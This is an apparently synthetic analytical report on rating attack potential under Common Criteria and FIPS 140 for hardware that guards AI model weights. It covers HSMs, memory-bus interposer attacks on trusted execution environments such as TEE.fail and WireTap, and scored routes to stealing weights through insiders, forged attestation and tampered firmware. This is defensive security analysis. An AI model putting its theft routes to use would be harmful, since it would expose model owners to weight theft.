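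Software is not always easy to replace either. Hurst describes products that have the OpenSSL library built into the program. These products keep using their old copy even if the owner updates OpenSSL on the computer, so the owner has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new build with the validated module.

### How AI could change the five factors

AI models can do some of the work that attackers do, such as reading code, writing programs and analysing measurements. This mainly affects the points for time and expertise.

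The score for elapsed time should fall first, at least for attacks on software. An AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision) can work around the clock, and an attacker can run many agents at once. Since the general table ignores the number of attackers, a thousand agents that finish in a day score the same for time as one agent that takes a day. Under the hardware-box rule for unattended machines, evaluators would divide an agent's running time by three, however much skilled work it did.

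Expertise should fall next, because a less skilled attacker can ask an AI model to explain a technique or write the code. The first step, from layman to proficient, adds 2 points in each phase on the smartcard table. A model that reliably turns published procedures into instructions for a beginner could remove those points.

The points for knowledge of the product may fall too, since an attacker who can reconstruct a program's design from its compiled code no longer needs confidential documents. O'Donoghue, in his notes on rating software attacks, asks whether evaluators should count reverse engineering as time spent and drop the requirement for knowledge. A chip's design is harder to reconstruct because someone has to remove the chip's layers and photograph them. AI could also help an attacker steal the documents, in which case the points for confidential information would depend on how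 well the developer protects its network.

The score for access should fall much less. An attacker still has to buy, steal or reach the device, and a model can't replace a chip destroyed in an experiment. Better analysis might reduce the number of chips or the time needed with the device. For an HSM on a network, agents could also try more commands in the same period, though heavy traffic makes detection more likely.

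The equipment score for physical attacks should fall least, since lasers and ion beam machines cost the same whoever plans the attack. The AI model may itself count as equipment, because ENISA includes cloud and online services. A model that anyone can use for a small fee would presumably be standard. A model released only to selected customers fits part of the definition of bespoke equipment, which covers tools with controlled distribution. An attack that needed such a model could score 11 points for equipment over the two phases, and this would drop to 3, the score for a standard tool, once the developer opened access to everyone.

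Two attacks from earlier sections show how uneven the effect could be. In the first, an expert works for seven months with a laptop. This scores 25 on the general table, just enough for the product to pass AVA_VAN.5. The second, the milling attack on an HSM, scores 31 on the table for hardware boxes, so the HSM meets AVA_VAN.4. Suppose, for illustration, that AI shortens the first attack to a month and the development of the second to under a week, and that a proficient person can then do all the work.

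| | Without AI | With AI | Highest grade met afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop attack, general table | 25 | 7 | none |
| HSM attack, table for boxes | 31 | 25 | AVA_VAN.4 |
| HSM attack, general table | 21 | 12 | AVA_VAN.2 |

On the table for boxes, 17 of the HSM attack's points come from the units, the equipment and the time alone with the target, none of which the assumptions change. The laptop attack has no such points and loses almost all its score. The choice of table also matters. In the third row, the general table gives so much weight to time that even the physical attack drops by two grades. Products that laboratories score with the general table, including most software, are therefore the most exposed to cheaper labour.

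### Whether an AI model is an expert

ENISA counts someone as an expert if they understand the technology deeply and can implement newly published attacks or devise new ones. Someone also qualifies if they can operate complex tools, such as a focused ion beam machine, that need more skill than a user's manual provides. Meeting either condition in one field, such as software attacks or cryptography, is enough.

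Current models probably meet much of the first description for software. Implementing an attack from a paper largely means understanding a written method, coding it and debugging the code, and programmers already use these models for similar work. ENISA also expects experts to adapt a technique to an unfamiliar target or its countermeasures, and a model that reproduces a published attack may still fail at that.

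Some evidence suggests that AI models can contribute to new work in cryptography. In late 2026 Anthropic published research, done with its model Claude, on the lattice problems that underlie several of the new quantum-resistant algorithms. The Block reports that Anthropic sees no practical threat from the work today. The US government said on 2 December that recent advances in AI did not immediately and widely threaten existing cryptography, but that the models' fast-changing abilities could create risks later. An attack too weak to use would not lower any product's score, so this result matters more for the definition of an expert than for any certificate.

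A model cannot meet the second description alone, because a person has to handle the chip and the machine. The model can advise the operator and interpret the images, which may make a proficient operator more capable. ENISA says that few people can use the most advanced tools efficiently, and a buyer often has to hire an operator along with the machine.

The definitions also assume that expertise belongs to a person. If a layman gives a model a target and the model does the rest, an evaluator could score the attacker as a layman with standard equipment, or score the model as an expert. The two readings differ by 9 points on the smartcard table. Because the lowest-scoring path counts, the first reading seems right if anyone can use the model. ENISA already has a comparable rule that lets evaluators count purpose-built attack software either as equipment or through the time and expertise that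 went into it.

### What tests of AI models leave out

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests the hacking skills of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the models try to break into. It also estimates each model's task horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. A longer horizon is evidence that models can replace more expert labour.

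Neither result converts directly into points. A horizon is the time a person would need for a task, whereas elapsed time in the tables is the time the attack takes. A model with a one-day horizon might finish a person's day of work in ten minutes. It might also succeed once in fifty attempts at an attack that would take a person a month, which could be enough for an attacker who can make that many attempts.

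A simulated network also normally contains weaknesses that the test's designers put there, while a certified product has already been searched for flaws. Simulated networks don't test physical attacks, such as opening a chip or lifting a seal. Their results are therefore stronger evidence for lowering the scores of network attacks than for lowering those of attacks on smartcards or HSM cases.

A more useful test for certifiers would be to have several people of similar skill try to exploit a known residual vulnerability in a product, half of them with an AI model. Certifiers could then add the difference in time directly to the attack potential table. Certification bodies already have the scores and descriptions of such vulnerabilities.

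### What certifiers and laboratories have said

Certifiers have said little in public about how to score attacks that use AI. O'Donoghue's slides include AI agents as a new topic but no suggested points for them. ENISA's list of reasons for revising the tables includes increased computing power and new tools, so it could cover AI models without a change of method.

Laboratories could use the same models to find flaws before certification. O'Donoghue's group wants a method for checking large amounts of code and a long list of public vulnerabilities in a limited time, and AI could speed up this work. However, evaluators handle design documents that only a few people may see, and sending these to an outside AI service would probably breach the developer's conditions, so a laboratory might have to run a model on its own computers.

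Without such help, evaluators will fall behind. ENISA considers it unreasonable to expect a laboratory to spend extra time on attacks. Evaluators may extrapolate how long a slow attack would take, but only if they have thought of the attack. An attacker whose agents are cheap to run can search for attacks without such a time limit.

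## Certified hardware that could guard model weights

An HSM can guard the key to a model's weights but not the weights in use, because the processor that runs the model (the accelerator, usually a GPU) must be able to read them. Different hardware therefore protects the weights in storage and in use, and different certificates cover it.

### From storage to the accelerator

An HSM is too small to hold the weights themselves. Marvell's LiquidSecurity 2, a card for data-centre servers, stores up to a million keys, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell Unveils LiquidSecurity 2 HSM*. A million 256-bit keys take up 32 megabytes, while a model with 100 billion weights takes up 100 gigabytes even at one byte per weight.

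Owners of large files usually get around this with two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a master key that stays inside the HSM encrypts the data key. When a server needs the weights, it sends the encrypted data key to the HSM, which decrypts and returns it. The server then has the data key in its own memory and, soon afterwards, the decrypted weights.

Next, the server copies the weights to the accelerator. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, reports that these transfers are unencrypted in ordinary deployments and follow a regular pattern. The weights then stay in the accelerator's memory in large, continuous blocks that the software reads repeatedly in a predictable order. The paper considers three kinds of attacker who could copy the weights without breaking into the serving software: one who controls another machine on the same infrastructure,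 one who controls another accelerator on the same internal network, and one who can attach a recording device to the server's wiring.

| Step | Product that may have a certificate | What the certificate can cover | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | encrypting drive or software library | correct encryption and handling of the key inside the module | who has permission to read the file |
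| Release of the data key | HSM | the master key, operator logins, permitted commands | a stolen login, and the data key after its release |
| Decryption on the server | software library at Level 1 or 2 | approved algorithms and self-tests | the server's memory |
| Transfer to the accelerator | processor and accelerator with trusted execution environments | encryption of the connection, if the maker includes it | an ordinary, unencrypted connection |
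| Use | the same | whatever the maker puts inside the certified scope | attacks that the maker excludes |

Even if an owner uses certified products for the first three steps, the weights may still be readable in the memory of every server that runs the model. The last two steps are the hardest to cover, and they continue for as long as the model is in service.

### One HSM with two certificates

Marvell advertises its LiquidSecurity cards as certified at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 and under Common Criteria. TrustCB, a Dutch certification body, certified the Marvell LS2 HSM under Common Criteria at EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 and ALC_FLR.3, which requires a procedure for handling reported flaws. The certification report (Haak, 2026) is dated 23 February. Singapore issued its own certificate for the product on 4 August 2026, with the same package, and it expires in August 2031.

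The Dutch certificate covers only one hardware version, one firmware version and two boot loader versions. The boot loader names suggest that Marvell built it from U-Boot, but they don't show which known flaws Marvell has repaired. The Singapore certificate, as sec-certs reproduces it, applies only to the version evaluated. Marvell's advertisement doesn't give a version for either scheme, so a buyer has to check that the FIPS and Common Criteria certificates list the same firmware. If they don't, no single device has both FIPS and Common Criteria certification.

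The table compares the two certificates, assuming that the versions match.

| | FIPS 140-3, Level 3 | Common Criteria, EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | the module has every protection on the list for Level 3 | no working attack scores below the threshold for High attack potential |
| Assumed attacker | none specified for the level | an attacker with High attack potential |
| Surroundings | operators follow the rules in the security policy | the surroundings match the security target |
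| Leaks through power use or timing | not measured, for lack of approved metrics | part of the evaluators' search for attacks |
| Misuse of permitted commands | tested only as far as the list requires | part of the evaluators' search for attacks |
| Algorithms | must be on NIST's approved list | chosen by the developer or the protection profile |

The Common Criteria column looks stronger, but a lot depends on where the HSM is kept. Marvell's security target follows EN 419 221-5, a European protection profile for HSMs used by trust service providers, which are companies that issue electronic signatures, seals and similar proofs under EU law. These companies normally keep their HSMs in rooms that only authorised administrators may enter. If the security target relies on such a room, AVA_VAN.5 mainly describes how well the HSM resists attacks through its commands. A buyer should therefore read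 the assumptions section of Haak's report first.

The profile was also written for signing keys, which raises questions about using it to protect weights. According to a Dutch report in the sec-certs database on a competing product, the Thales Luna K7, the profile allows an HSM to import and export keys and to store them outside the HSM in protected form. If a master key was generated elsewhere and then imported, other copies may still exist. An HSM also works correctly when it returns a data key to a server with a valid login, even if a thief is using that login.

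SGS Brightsight, a laboratory in Delft, tested the Thales HSM for the Dutch scheme and the Marvell HSM for Singapore. The laboratory may therefore have missed the same weaknesses in these two competing products, as evaluators did in Infineon's chips before the EUCLEAK attack.

### Why a FIPS level does not convert into attack potential

An HSM can reach FIPS 140 Level 3 without passing AVA_VAN.5, or the reverse, so one scale can't be converted into the other. A buyer who sees an HSM with both certificates might wrongly conclude that Level 3 amounts to High attack potential.

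The HSM in the earlier milling example could have the strong case, cover switch and individual logins that FIPS 140 Level 3 requires. But the milling attack scores 31 on the table for hardware boxes, and AVA_VAN.5 requires every successful attack to score at least 35. The HSM could therefore meet Level 3 while resisting attackers with no more than Moderate attack potential.

In the opposite case, a developer sells an HSM with a plain metal case, no tamper response and one shared administrator password. In the security target, the developer assumes a guarded room and trustworthy administrators. Evaluators find no attack through the HSM's commands that scores below 35, so it passes AVA_VAN.5. Under FIPS 140 it could not get above Level 2, because Level 3 requires tamper response and individual logins regardless of where the device is installed.

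A researcher could collect all products with both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates and report which AVA_VAN grades usually accompany each FIPS level. This would give a rough expectation for similar products in similar environments, but it would also reflect what vendors chose to pay for.

### The service around the HSM

Cloud customers usually access HSMs through a key service, which passes their requests to HSMs in the provider's data centres. In *Marvell Extends Collaboration with Microsoft*, a company announcement published by EEJournal, a Microsoft executive says that Marvell's LiquidSecurity HSMs power three such services: Azure Key Vault, Azure Key Vault Managed HSM and Cloud HSM.

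Marvell's certificate covers the card but not the Microsoft software that decides which customer may use which key. A mistake in that software could let an attacker decrypt a data key even if the card works as certified. Microsoft also chooses when to update the card's firmware, and an update can replace the certified version with one the certificate doesn't cover.

Thales tells customers in *Common Criteria/eIDAS Compliance* that validation means only that a given version of an HSM is suitable for use within a larger framework of operational security. For instance, the HSM produces logs, but the customer's security rules determine whether anybody reads them. The Luna certificate listed there runs from September 2025 to September 2030.

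### What processor makers promise

A trusted execution environment could protect the weights during the last two steps. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) explains that such an environment separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. The processor produces a signed attestation of the code it is running, and the customer can check the signature before sending anything secret. A weight owner could have a key service release the data key only to servers that pass this check.

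Intel's versions of the technology are SGX, which protects single programs, and TDX, which protects whole virtual machines. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, also protects virtual machines. Nvidia has sold accelerators with a confidential mode since the H100 in 2023, according to a timeline on Unmitigated Risk. The large cloud companies now market such systems for AI.

Intel and AMD don't promise that their environments withstand someone who can tamper with the server. Intel describes its memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality against physical attackers. It gives no protection against attackers who alter memory or replay its old contents. Intel cites its own 2021 paper, so this position predates the recent attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) puts physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

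These exclusions would limit any certificate for such a processor. If a Common Criteria security target followed Intel's or AMD's statements, evaluators would have no reason to test the memory wiring, even at AVA_VAN.5. A FIPS 140 validation of an encryption unit inside the processor would cover that unit but not the data in main memory. A buyer who sees a certificate for a processor or accelerator should first check whether it excludes physical attacks.

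### Three attacks on server memory

In 2025 academic teams published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that show how much these exclusions matter. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's memory and its processor. WireTap and TEE.fail only record the encrypted traffic, while Battering RAM interferes with it so the processor reads or writes memory it should not reach.

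All three depend on how servers encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value until the key changes. An attacker who knows which values to expect can recognise them without decrypting anything. Intel's older memory encryption for consumer PCs resisted this because the encrypted value varied with every write. According to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), Intel dropped this variation when it raised the amount of memory that could be encrypted from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

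| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers | Intel SGX and AMD SEV | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, on servers with newer DDR5 memory |
| What it exposed | the key with which a server signs attestations | protected memory, including attestation keys | attestation keys, other private keys, a network's master key |
| Reported cost | under $1,000 | under 50 euros | under $1,000 |
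| Access | physical access to the server | brief access to the motherboard | physical access and control of the operating system |

Researchers had previously put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues say computer hobbyists could build theirs with second-hand equipment. The WireTap team extracted a server's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SecurityWeek. KU Leuven, whose researchers co-wrote the Battering RAM paper, says attackers could reach the motherboard through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance, and that the attack leaves no trace.

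The theft of attestation keys is the most serious result for an owner of weights. An attacker with a stolen key can sign a false statement that any computer is a genuine protected server. Chuang and colleagues did this while the processor's official status was fully trusted and up to date. They also ran a language-model application with no protection, reusing an Nvidia attestation from a different machine, and it passed the check. A key service that relied on the same check would send the data key to the attacker's computer.

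TEE.fail can also extract secrets directly. The researchers took a private key from one computer in Secret, a blockchain network whose computers all share a master key, and used it to obtain the master key. The weights of a model that runs on thousands of servers are a similar shared secret, since compromising one server is enough to obtain them. The published demonstrations extracted keys, not weights, although the Unmitigated Risk timeline lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. A timeline entry is weak evidence of how practical that attack was.

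### The makers' answers

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position on physical attacks. Intel also did not plan to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for WireTap or Battering RAM. It recommends an integrity mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, which alter memory addresses. That mode does not stop an attacker who only records memory traffic, and TEE.fail affects both processor families. AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail.

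Evaluators and the sec-certs researchers both look for known flaws in public sources. They could miss a weakness that never appears in the catalogue because the maker regards it as out of scope.

The makers say they designed server environments for data centres, where the operator provides physical security. Chuang and colleagues accept this but object that many customers use the technology because they don't want to trust the operator. Each argument holds for some customers, depending on who runs the servers. The attacks matter little to a company that runs its own model in its own guarded data centre, unless it fears its own technicians, but they remove most of the protection the technology was supposed to give a company that sends its weights to somebody else's servers.

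Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors through software updates, according to Chuang and colleagues, so repairing the weakness requires new hardware. Until then, some customers check where a server is located, and they can choose to accept only processors known to be in a secure place. Intel points out that platform owners can identify the machines they control during attestation. Customers who rely on location depend again on the building's guards and procedures.

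### TEE.fail scored as an attack on a hardware box

The attack potential tables can be used to rate how much effort TEE.fail takes. The table for hardware boxes is the closest fit, since it covers attacks on whole devices on their owner's premises. Suppose the target server holds model weights in a trusted execution environment and the attacker already controls its operating system.

The entries for identification follow from what the researchers did:

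- Time: they built the device, worked out how the processor distributes data across memory, and broke several systems. This must have taken more than 180 hours of labour, so it scores 5.
- Expertise: by their own account hobbyists can build the device, so only the work on the processor and the cryptography needs an expert, which scores 2.
- Knowledge: they worked out the memory layout themselves and appear to have needed no confidential documents, which scores 0.
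- Samples: a server without the victim's weights is enough for practice. It matches JIL's functional sample and scores 2.
- Equipment: JIL lists signal analysers as specialised, which scores 3.
- Window of opportunity: they worked on their own machines, which scores 0.

Someone who repeats the attack from instructions needs the skill of a good amateur, which is how JIL defines proficient. Reading the key is quick (a press report quoted on Schneier on Security calls TEE.fail a three-minute attack), but the table allows up to a day because the attacker also has to fit the device and prepare the operating system. The exploitation columns differ only in where the server stands. In the guarded hall, the attacker needs several hours alone with it.

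| Factor | Identification | Exploitation, unattended server | Exploitation, guarded hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Expertise | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Samples | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Subtotal | 12 | 11 | 14 |

The total is 23 points for the unattended server, which meets AVA_VAN.3, and 26 for the guarded hall, which meets AVA_VAN.4. Both are well below the 35 points required for AVA_VAN.5.

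An evaluator could score some of these entries differently. Rating the second-hand equipment as standard because of its price would take off 4 points, and assuming that a practised attacker needs under an hour would take off another 2, leaving the unattended server with 17. If the evaluator instead required experts in several fields and counted the practice server as fully operational, because it contains genuine attestation keys, the total would be 28. The server falls short of AVA_VAN.5 in every case.

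If the owner's key service accepts any genuine processor, an attacker may not need the victim's server. The attacker can buy a server, extract its attestation key at home and use the key to request the weights. Exploitation then scores 9, because anyone can buy the second machine too, and the total drops to 21. Evaluators who applied ENISA's smartcard rule on shared keys might award no exploitation points, since the first attacker can pass on the extracted key. That would leave 12 points, below the lowest band. Guards in the owner's data hall don't affect either total, so restricting the key service to listed processors would help more here than better locks.

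### Where the table fits a server badly

JIL measures the window of opportunity by how long the attacker needs, not by how well the place is guarded. If the attacker in the hall needed less than an hour, the window would score only 1 and the total would be 24, one point short of AVA_VAN.4, whether the hall had a single guard or cameras, escorts and searches at the door. The only other option is to decide that the surroundings make the attack impossible and exclude it. The scale has nothing between a few points and exclusion, even though a data centre gets most of its protection from the building.

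The table also has no entry for control of the operating system. A cloud company's administrator already has that control, but an outsider would first have to break into the server, which might be harder than everything in the table. Evaluators could reasonably add that work to the time and expertise, but without JIL's promised advice on software attacks, they have to decide for themselves.

The server's score is also surprisingly close to the HSM's. The milling attack on the HSM scores 31 and TEE.fail in the guarded hall scores 26, with the same points for the attacker's time alone with the target. Both are in the Moderate band. The HSM attack scores 5 points more because it needs restricted documents, an extra practice unit and a more skilled attacker at the end. The HSM has a wire mesh and erases its keys when it detects an intruder, while an ordinary server has only a lid. The table gives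 no points for such defences directly. It counts only the extra work they cause, and in the example the milling machine made that work fairly easy.

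## Rating the protection of model weights as a whole

A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights and can take it from any machine, employee or supplier that handles one. Rating the protection as a whole would therefore mean scoring every route to a copy. Evaluators could extend the attack potential method to do this, but weights differ in important ways from the keys that certified products usually protect.

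### How weights differ from keys

Model weights are far larger than keys, which helps the defender because a thief has to move all that data. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, assumes in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the most advanced models take up terabytes. Over a connection limited to 50 kilobits a second, a thief could send out a 256-bit key in about five thousandths of a second, but a terabyte would take about five years.

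The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that uses this difference. Hardware would cap the rate at which data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that a theft would take too long even if nobody noticed it. The cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. At 50 kilobits a second, a data centre could send out roughly a thousand English words a second. That might be enough for a company that uses the model for its own research, but not for a public service with thousands of simultaneous users. A thief could also compress the weights. Storing each one in 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the time needed for the theft from five years to about 15 months.

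Weights also exist in more copies than keys do. An owner can keep a key in two or three HSMs, whereas a popular model runs on many servers, each of which exposes the weights during use. RAND points out that most people who use a model don't need free access to its weights, so a company can put the weights behind an interface that makes them hard to copy. An HSM does the same for keys, but an HSM for weights would have to enclose the accelerators as well.

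Stolen weights cannot be revoked, whereas a bank that learns of a stolen key can replace it and soon make the old one useless. To run the model, the thief also needs enough computing power and the model's architecture, which RAND considers harder to protect than the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). It cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

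Weights lose value as better models appear. Common Criteria can take this into account because it treats an attack as impossible if it takes longer than the secret stays useful. If a company replaces its best model every year, a theft that needs five years of copying fails. But this reasoning applies only to the copying. An intruder who has spent a year learning the company's network can use the same knowledge to steal the next model, and an outdated model may still be dangerous if misused.

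### Four routes to one model

Suppose a company runs a one-terabyte model for customers on servers in a guarded data hall. An HSM holds the master key, and the servers decrypt the weights before copying them to the accelerators. The company has no cap on outgoing data. The table scores four ways to steal the weights, using the general table and these assumptions:

- Remote intrusion: an expert finds a new flaw in software that faces the internet, maps the network from inside, and copies the weights slowly over several weeks. The whole operation takes four months.
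- Bribed insider: an engineer who already has permission to read the weights copies them within a day.
- Physical attack: an expert builds a device that records the weights as a server sends them to an accelerator. After three months of work, the attacker poses as a maintenance technician and spends a few hours with the server.
- Tampered component: a team alters the firmware of a network card before delivery so that the card later sends out the weights.

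| Factor | Remote intrusion | Bribed insider | Physical attack | Tampered component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 13 | 0* | 10 | 19* |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0* | 0 | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | 10* | 1* | 1* | 4* |
| Equipment | 4 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | 33 | 4 | 21 | 45 |
| Attack potential | Beyond High | Basic | High | Beyond High |

An asterisk marks an entry that the general table cannot rate sensibly. The window of opportunity has an asterisk in every column because, as with the server attack scored earlier, the points barely reflect how closely the target is guarded. An intruder who spends five weeks on an unmonitored network scores 10, while one who needs two hours on a closely watched network scores 1.

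To supply a tampered component, the attacker needs access to the supplier or the delivery route, and the scale doesn't describe that kind of access. Evaluators might not score this attack at all, because CCMB expects secure delivery procedures to prevent anyone from substituting a product on its way to the customer. Evaluators check those procedures in another part of the evaluation.

The insider's score depends almost entirely on what the evaluator counts. The total of 4 leaves out finding and persuading the engineer. If that takes three months, time scores 10, and if the evaluator also awards 11 points for critical information, the total is 25, just enough to pass AVA_VAN.5. An attack by a spy who gets a job at the company and waits more than six months for access scores 19 for time and 23 in total. None of these scores includes the bribe, because the table has no row for money.

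The table also gives no credit for requiring two people to approve any operation on the weights, which is one of the main defences against insiders. The thief must then corrupt two engineers, but two proficient people score the same for expertise as one. The extra recruiting might add points for time if the evaluator counts it.

### What the assumptions remove

Because the lowest-scoring path counts, the company in the example scores 4 and fails at every grade. If its security target assumed trustworthy staff, evaluators would exclude the insider, and the score would rise to 21, which meets AVA_VAN.4. If the security target also assumed that only authorised people enter the data hall, evaluators would exclude the physical attack too, and the score would rise to 33, which meets AVA_VAN.5.

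The company has not changed its protection, and the two assumptions concern exactly the people an owner of valuable weights should worry about. Most of the experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. A useful rating of a whole organisation would have to include its staff and guards, or at least give the score both with and without them.

The score of 33 is also fragile, because it assumes that the attackers have to find a new flaw. If somebody publishes a flaw with a working attack program and the company is slow to install the patch, a proficient attacker with ordinary equipment might need two weeks. That gives 2 points for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for access, for a total of 9, which is rated Basic.

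### The top of the scale

The highest possible total on the general table is 57. The lone expert who works for seven months with a laptop scores 25, which reaches the top band, and that band covers more than half of the scale.

Thiergart and colleagues assume a much stronger attacker, with operations comparable to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of published research, working for years with up to $1 billion. In one year, such a programme does about 1,700 times as much work as the expert does in seven months. Both score 19 for time, and the programme scores only 2 points more for expertise, despite its many specialists.

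CCMB advises whoever writes a security target to score every attack that must not succeed and pick the grade that matches the highest score. This leads to the same difficulty, because if the company wants to withstand the tampered component, it needs resistance to an attack that scores 45, and no grade requires more than 25.

The attack potential scale in Common Criteria could include further steps for time, staff and budget. RAND instead classified attackers by their resources, in five categories that run from amateurs to the most important operations of the most capable states. For 38 methods of attack, it estimated how likely an operation in each category would be to succeed against an average technology company. These estimates came from interviews and workshops with experts, who agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about states. Experts would probably also disagree about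 extra steps at the top of the attack potential scale, and laboratories could hardly check those steps by testing.

RAND also objects to judging security by the full cost of an attack. States build tools and reuse them, so a further operation costs them much less than the full amount. Suppose a state has already altered the firmware of the same network card for another operation. Adapting that firmware might take one expert a month and require no new documents. The score would be 4 for time, 6 for expertise, 4 for access and 7 for equipment, a total of 21 instead of 45. ENISA's cut-off rule for new techniques doesn't help here, because states usually keep their techniques secret.

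### One path or a whole campaign

Evaluators score one attack path against one product, whereas a state may try many paths into an organisation. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND. If an attacker has ten independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. A score for the easiest route does not reflect this combined chance, because it measures effort rather than probability.

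Routes to the weights are seldom independent. A bribed cleaner, for example, could attach a device that makes a remote intrusion much easier. CCMB's table can't combine attacks on people, buildings and software any better than it combines flaws in one product. RAND doesn't calculate combinations either. It counts a method as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if other methods are needed to finish the theft, whereas Common Criteria evaluators would count only the complete chain of attacks.

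Some attacks don't exploit a flaw in any product. RAND's list includes distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. The attacker uses the service as any customer would, so there would be no reason to cover distillation in an evaluation of the servers. The new model imitates the old one without copying its weights, but it may be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

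### Whether one stolen copy should end the score

Smartcard evaluators award no exploitation points when the identification phase has already revealed a key that all units share. Chip makers can avoid this by giving every chip its own key, but a company can't give every server a different model.

The case for applying the rule to weights is that the first thief can give the file to anyone, so nobody has to repeat the theft. RAND refers to at least one leading model that leaked irreversibly. Adding points for a second theft would make the protection look stronger than it is. A strict score would also push companies to keep fewer copies, as RAND recommends.

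The case against leaving out exploitation depends on where the attacker gets the first copy of the secret. An attacker can extract a shared key from a practice smartcard, but if a model runs only in its developer's data centre, a practice server doesn't contain the weights. The attacker still has to get into the real data centre and carry out the attack there, and evaluators record this work under exploitation. Without it, a server in a guarded data centre would get the same score as one in an unlocked building. The memory-bus attack in the previous section would score 12 in both places.

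The rating therefore depends mainly on whether the attacker can practise on a machine that holds the weights. RAND lists five settings that need protection, and one of them is on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own computers. Suppose a customer has such a server and an expert there spends more than a month extracting the weights with specialised equipment and public information. On the table for hardware boxes, identification scores 5 for time, 2 for expertise, 4 for a fully operational unit and 3 for equipment. By analogy with the smartcard rule, exploitation adds nothing, because the weights have already been extracted. The total is 14, the lowest score in the Basic band, compared with 26 for the attack in the guarded hall.

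For weights that never leave the developer's data centers, evaluators should count both phases of the first theft and state separately that later thefts take no effort. The lowest-scoring attack path would then lead to the least protected copy. A forgotten backup on an ordinary file server could therefore determine the whole company's score, however well the company protects its accelerators.

### What carries over from Common Criteria

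The points are the weakest part of the method for this purpose, and a company could use much of the rest without them. It could describe each route to the weights by the same five factors and add entries for money, detection and the number of people the thief must corrupt. If two reviewers disagreed about the bribed engineer, they would then see that only one of them had counted the months of recruiting.

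The rule about the lowest-scoring path helps a company decide where to spend money. In the example, a stronger server case would raise the score of the physical attack, but the company would be no safer as long as one engineer could copy the weights in a day. Requiring a second person to approve copying would probably protect the weights better and cost less.

Independent testing needs a wider scope than a laboratory evaluation. RAND recommends that companies hire outside specialists to attack their systems with full access to the design and code, and that the exercise include insiders. The team could document each successful route as an evaluator does, in enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. Its report should also state the assumptions, because a team barred from bribing staff or entering the building leaves out routes a real attacker could take.

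A company could also re-rate the protection of its model weights after events it chooses in advance, such as a published flaw in software it runs, a new data centre, or evidence that AI models have made a type of attack quicker. The rating in the example could fall from 33 to 9 overnight, so an annual review would be too slow for internet-facing software. An annual review may be enough for physical attacks, which depend more on equipment.

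### What the security frameworks ask for

RAND's report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each category of attacker. They are unrelated to the four levels of FIPS 140. The table lists the measures at SL1 to SL4 that come closest to certified hardware.

| RAND level | Attackers to withstand | Related measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | devices that check their own start-up code |
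| SL2 | professionals making opportunistic attacks | encryption keys in a key management system; hardware security keys for sensitive logins |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | dedicated devices for storing the weights |
| SL4 | most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | trusted execution environments where available; hardware limits on the output rate |

RAND gives FIPS 140-3 as an example of a standard that favors clarity over flexibility, and places its own levels closer to that approach. Unlike FIPS 140, RAND ties each level to a type of attacker. It also says that its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

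*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance by American and allied security agencies, tells organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in an HSM. The instruction doesn't specify a FIPS level or an AVA_VAN grade, so an HSM without any certificate would satisfy it.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft of early requirements for SL5 is more specific. It comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI companies. The draft requires devices that encrypt traffic between sites to contain cryptographic modules validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Each connection needs two such devices in series, from different suppliers. The draft doesn't use attack potential, and it mentions Common Criteria only by ISO number, in a passage copied from NIST. One likely reason is that the draft adds requirements to NIST's catalogue of security controls, in which validated cryptography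 normally means FIPS 140.

Level 3 fits the draft's attacker poorly, because no part of the test estimates what 1,000 well-funded specialists could do. Thiergart and colleagues say that Type 1 encryptors, which the US National Security Agency certifies for classified information, may be preferable if the government cooperates, and they list the choice between Level 3 and Type 1 as an open question. Requiring AVA_VAN.5 as well would at least add a search for attacks, though its threshold is also far below what such an attacker could do.

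The two-supplier rule protects against a flaw in one product, but two suppliers can buy the same chip or hire the same laboratory. In the EUCLEAK case, one laboratory had evaluated all the affected chips. The draft could reduce this risk by also requiring different chips and laboratories.

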